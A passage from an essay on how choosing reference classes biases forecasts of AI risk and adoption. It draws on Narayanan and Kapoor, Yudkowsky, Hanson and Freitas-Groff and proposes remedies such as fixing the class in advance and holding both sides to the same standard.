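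Narayanan and Kapoor argue much as Yudkowsky did in 2005, although they draw nearly opposite conclusions about the danger. Both sides deny that there is a useful reference class, then fall back on a default that they still have to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor's default is that a government should not restrict people on the basis of a risk estimate it can't justify to them. Yudkowsky's is to reason about how a self-improving AI would work.

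### How a preferred answer steers the search

People can be honest and still make a biased choice of class. Suppose ten classes seem reasonable for AI, of which three suggest that it will be very unreliable and three that it will be very reliable. If a pessimist and an optimist each look through the list until they find a class that seems convincing, both can find support for their view and quote a correct base rate for a class that AI does belong to.

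Someone defending a reference class can also change the outcome in question after seeing counterexamples, and will then rarely lose the argument. In the 2010 discussion, one participant argued that forecasts of great change usually fail, citing predictions that a resource was about to run out or that a recession would end capitalism. Yudkowsky answered with nuclear weapons, powered flight and the Moon landing. The participant replied that none of these had altered long-run trends such as economic growth of about 3% a year. That reply may be fair, but it changes the outcome from whether unprecedented things happen to whether they affect growth.

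People can also protect a conclusion by making their own class the default. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI is like earlier technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise, so the burden of proof falls on their critics. Some people who worry about AI do the reverse, and answer every reassuring precedent by saying that future AI will be too powerful for it to apply. If no past case could count against that answer, it isn't based on past cases.

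Whole communities can be biased in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and then work among others who believe it too. To them, the arrival of a new species may seem the obvious comparison. Sceptics who have spent their careers watching new technology disappoint its backers will presumably likewise think first of electricity's forty-year delay.

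### Remedies

There are some simple ways to make the choice of class harder to manipulate. None of them can show which class is right.

The parties should name the class before looking up its failure rate. For the refund agent, a company could write down "business software that can move money, in its first year" before anyone counts the failures. This works well for obscure classes but poorly for famous ones, because everyone who proposes airliners already knows they are safe. It would help if one side chose the features that define the class and the other collected the cases. Both should also agree in advance on which outcome to count and how to measure exposure, so nobody can change them later.

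In 2010 Yudkowsky suggested listing past events without their labels and asking how much can be inferred from them about the new one. Without its label, the electricity example becomes the claim that a technology spread slowly because companies had to rebuild their factories and reorganise their staff. The same cause will apply to AI if companies have to reorganise around it, but much less if an agent can take over a remote worker's job with the same e-mail account and the same instructions. Researchers can measure how much companies reorganise, and both sides should care about the answer.

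Both sides' reference classes should be held to the same standard. Someone who rejects electricity as a reference class because AI is too different should not accept the arrival of humans without explaining why it is closer. Similarly, if four general-purpose technologies are enough to predict how fast AI will spread, a critic can reasonably ask why a few past extinctions don't count as evidence. Yudkowsky applied this kind of test to Hanson in 2010. He said Hanson expected AIs to trade peacefully with humans because contact between societies had grown more peaceful as technology advanced, but didn't draw the same conclusion about aliens.

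The standard should also cover units. *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that AI must be more reliable than any past technology because people will depend on it more. A reader replied that computer servers typically achieve "five nines", or 99.999%. Another reader calculated that human drivers reach about six nines, since they crash roughly once in 100,000 miles and pass several hazards in each mile. The server figure is a share of time and the driver figure is a share of hazards, so comparing them doesn't show that drivers are more reliable than servers. Neither figure shows how reliable AI will be, and the original argument is only about how reliable it needs to be.

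It helps to show the result under the rival class, because sometimes the decision is the same. *AI 2027* supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Both also oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. These policies make sense whether AI is more like the internet or more like a new kind of agent.

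Other policies depend on the choice of reference class. *AI as Normal Technology* favours making powerful AI widely available, so that many people can use it for defence and no single company controls it. This policy could be disastrous if the AI were a superintelligence that nobody could control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and recommend pursuing such policies cautiously while preparing to change course.

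In his 2005 message, Yudkowsky raised an objection that applies to all four remedies. He declined to say what makes a class "obvious", because each criterion he listed would give people another opportunity to argue for the answer they wanted. That risk is real, particularly with a vague criterion such as a "shared cause". But without criteria, people can already choose whichever class gives them that answer, and a written criterion at least gives an opponent something definite to challenge.

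Freitas-Groff replies more optimistically to the charge that reference classes only lead to "reference class tennis". He argues that even when many classes are possible, some are more plausible than others, and the spread of their estimates can suggest a reasonable range. Comparing the classes also shows which one someone has to rely on to get a high or low estimate. In his own estimates, the worry about extinction grows with the weight given to what humans did to other animals.

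This is a good reason to publish several classes, but the range of answers they give is only as useful as the selection of classes. If everyone who proposes a class already has a view about AI, that range may mostly reflect how much those people disagree.
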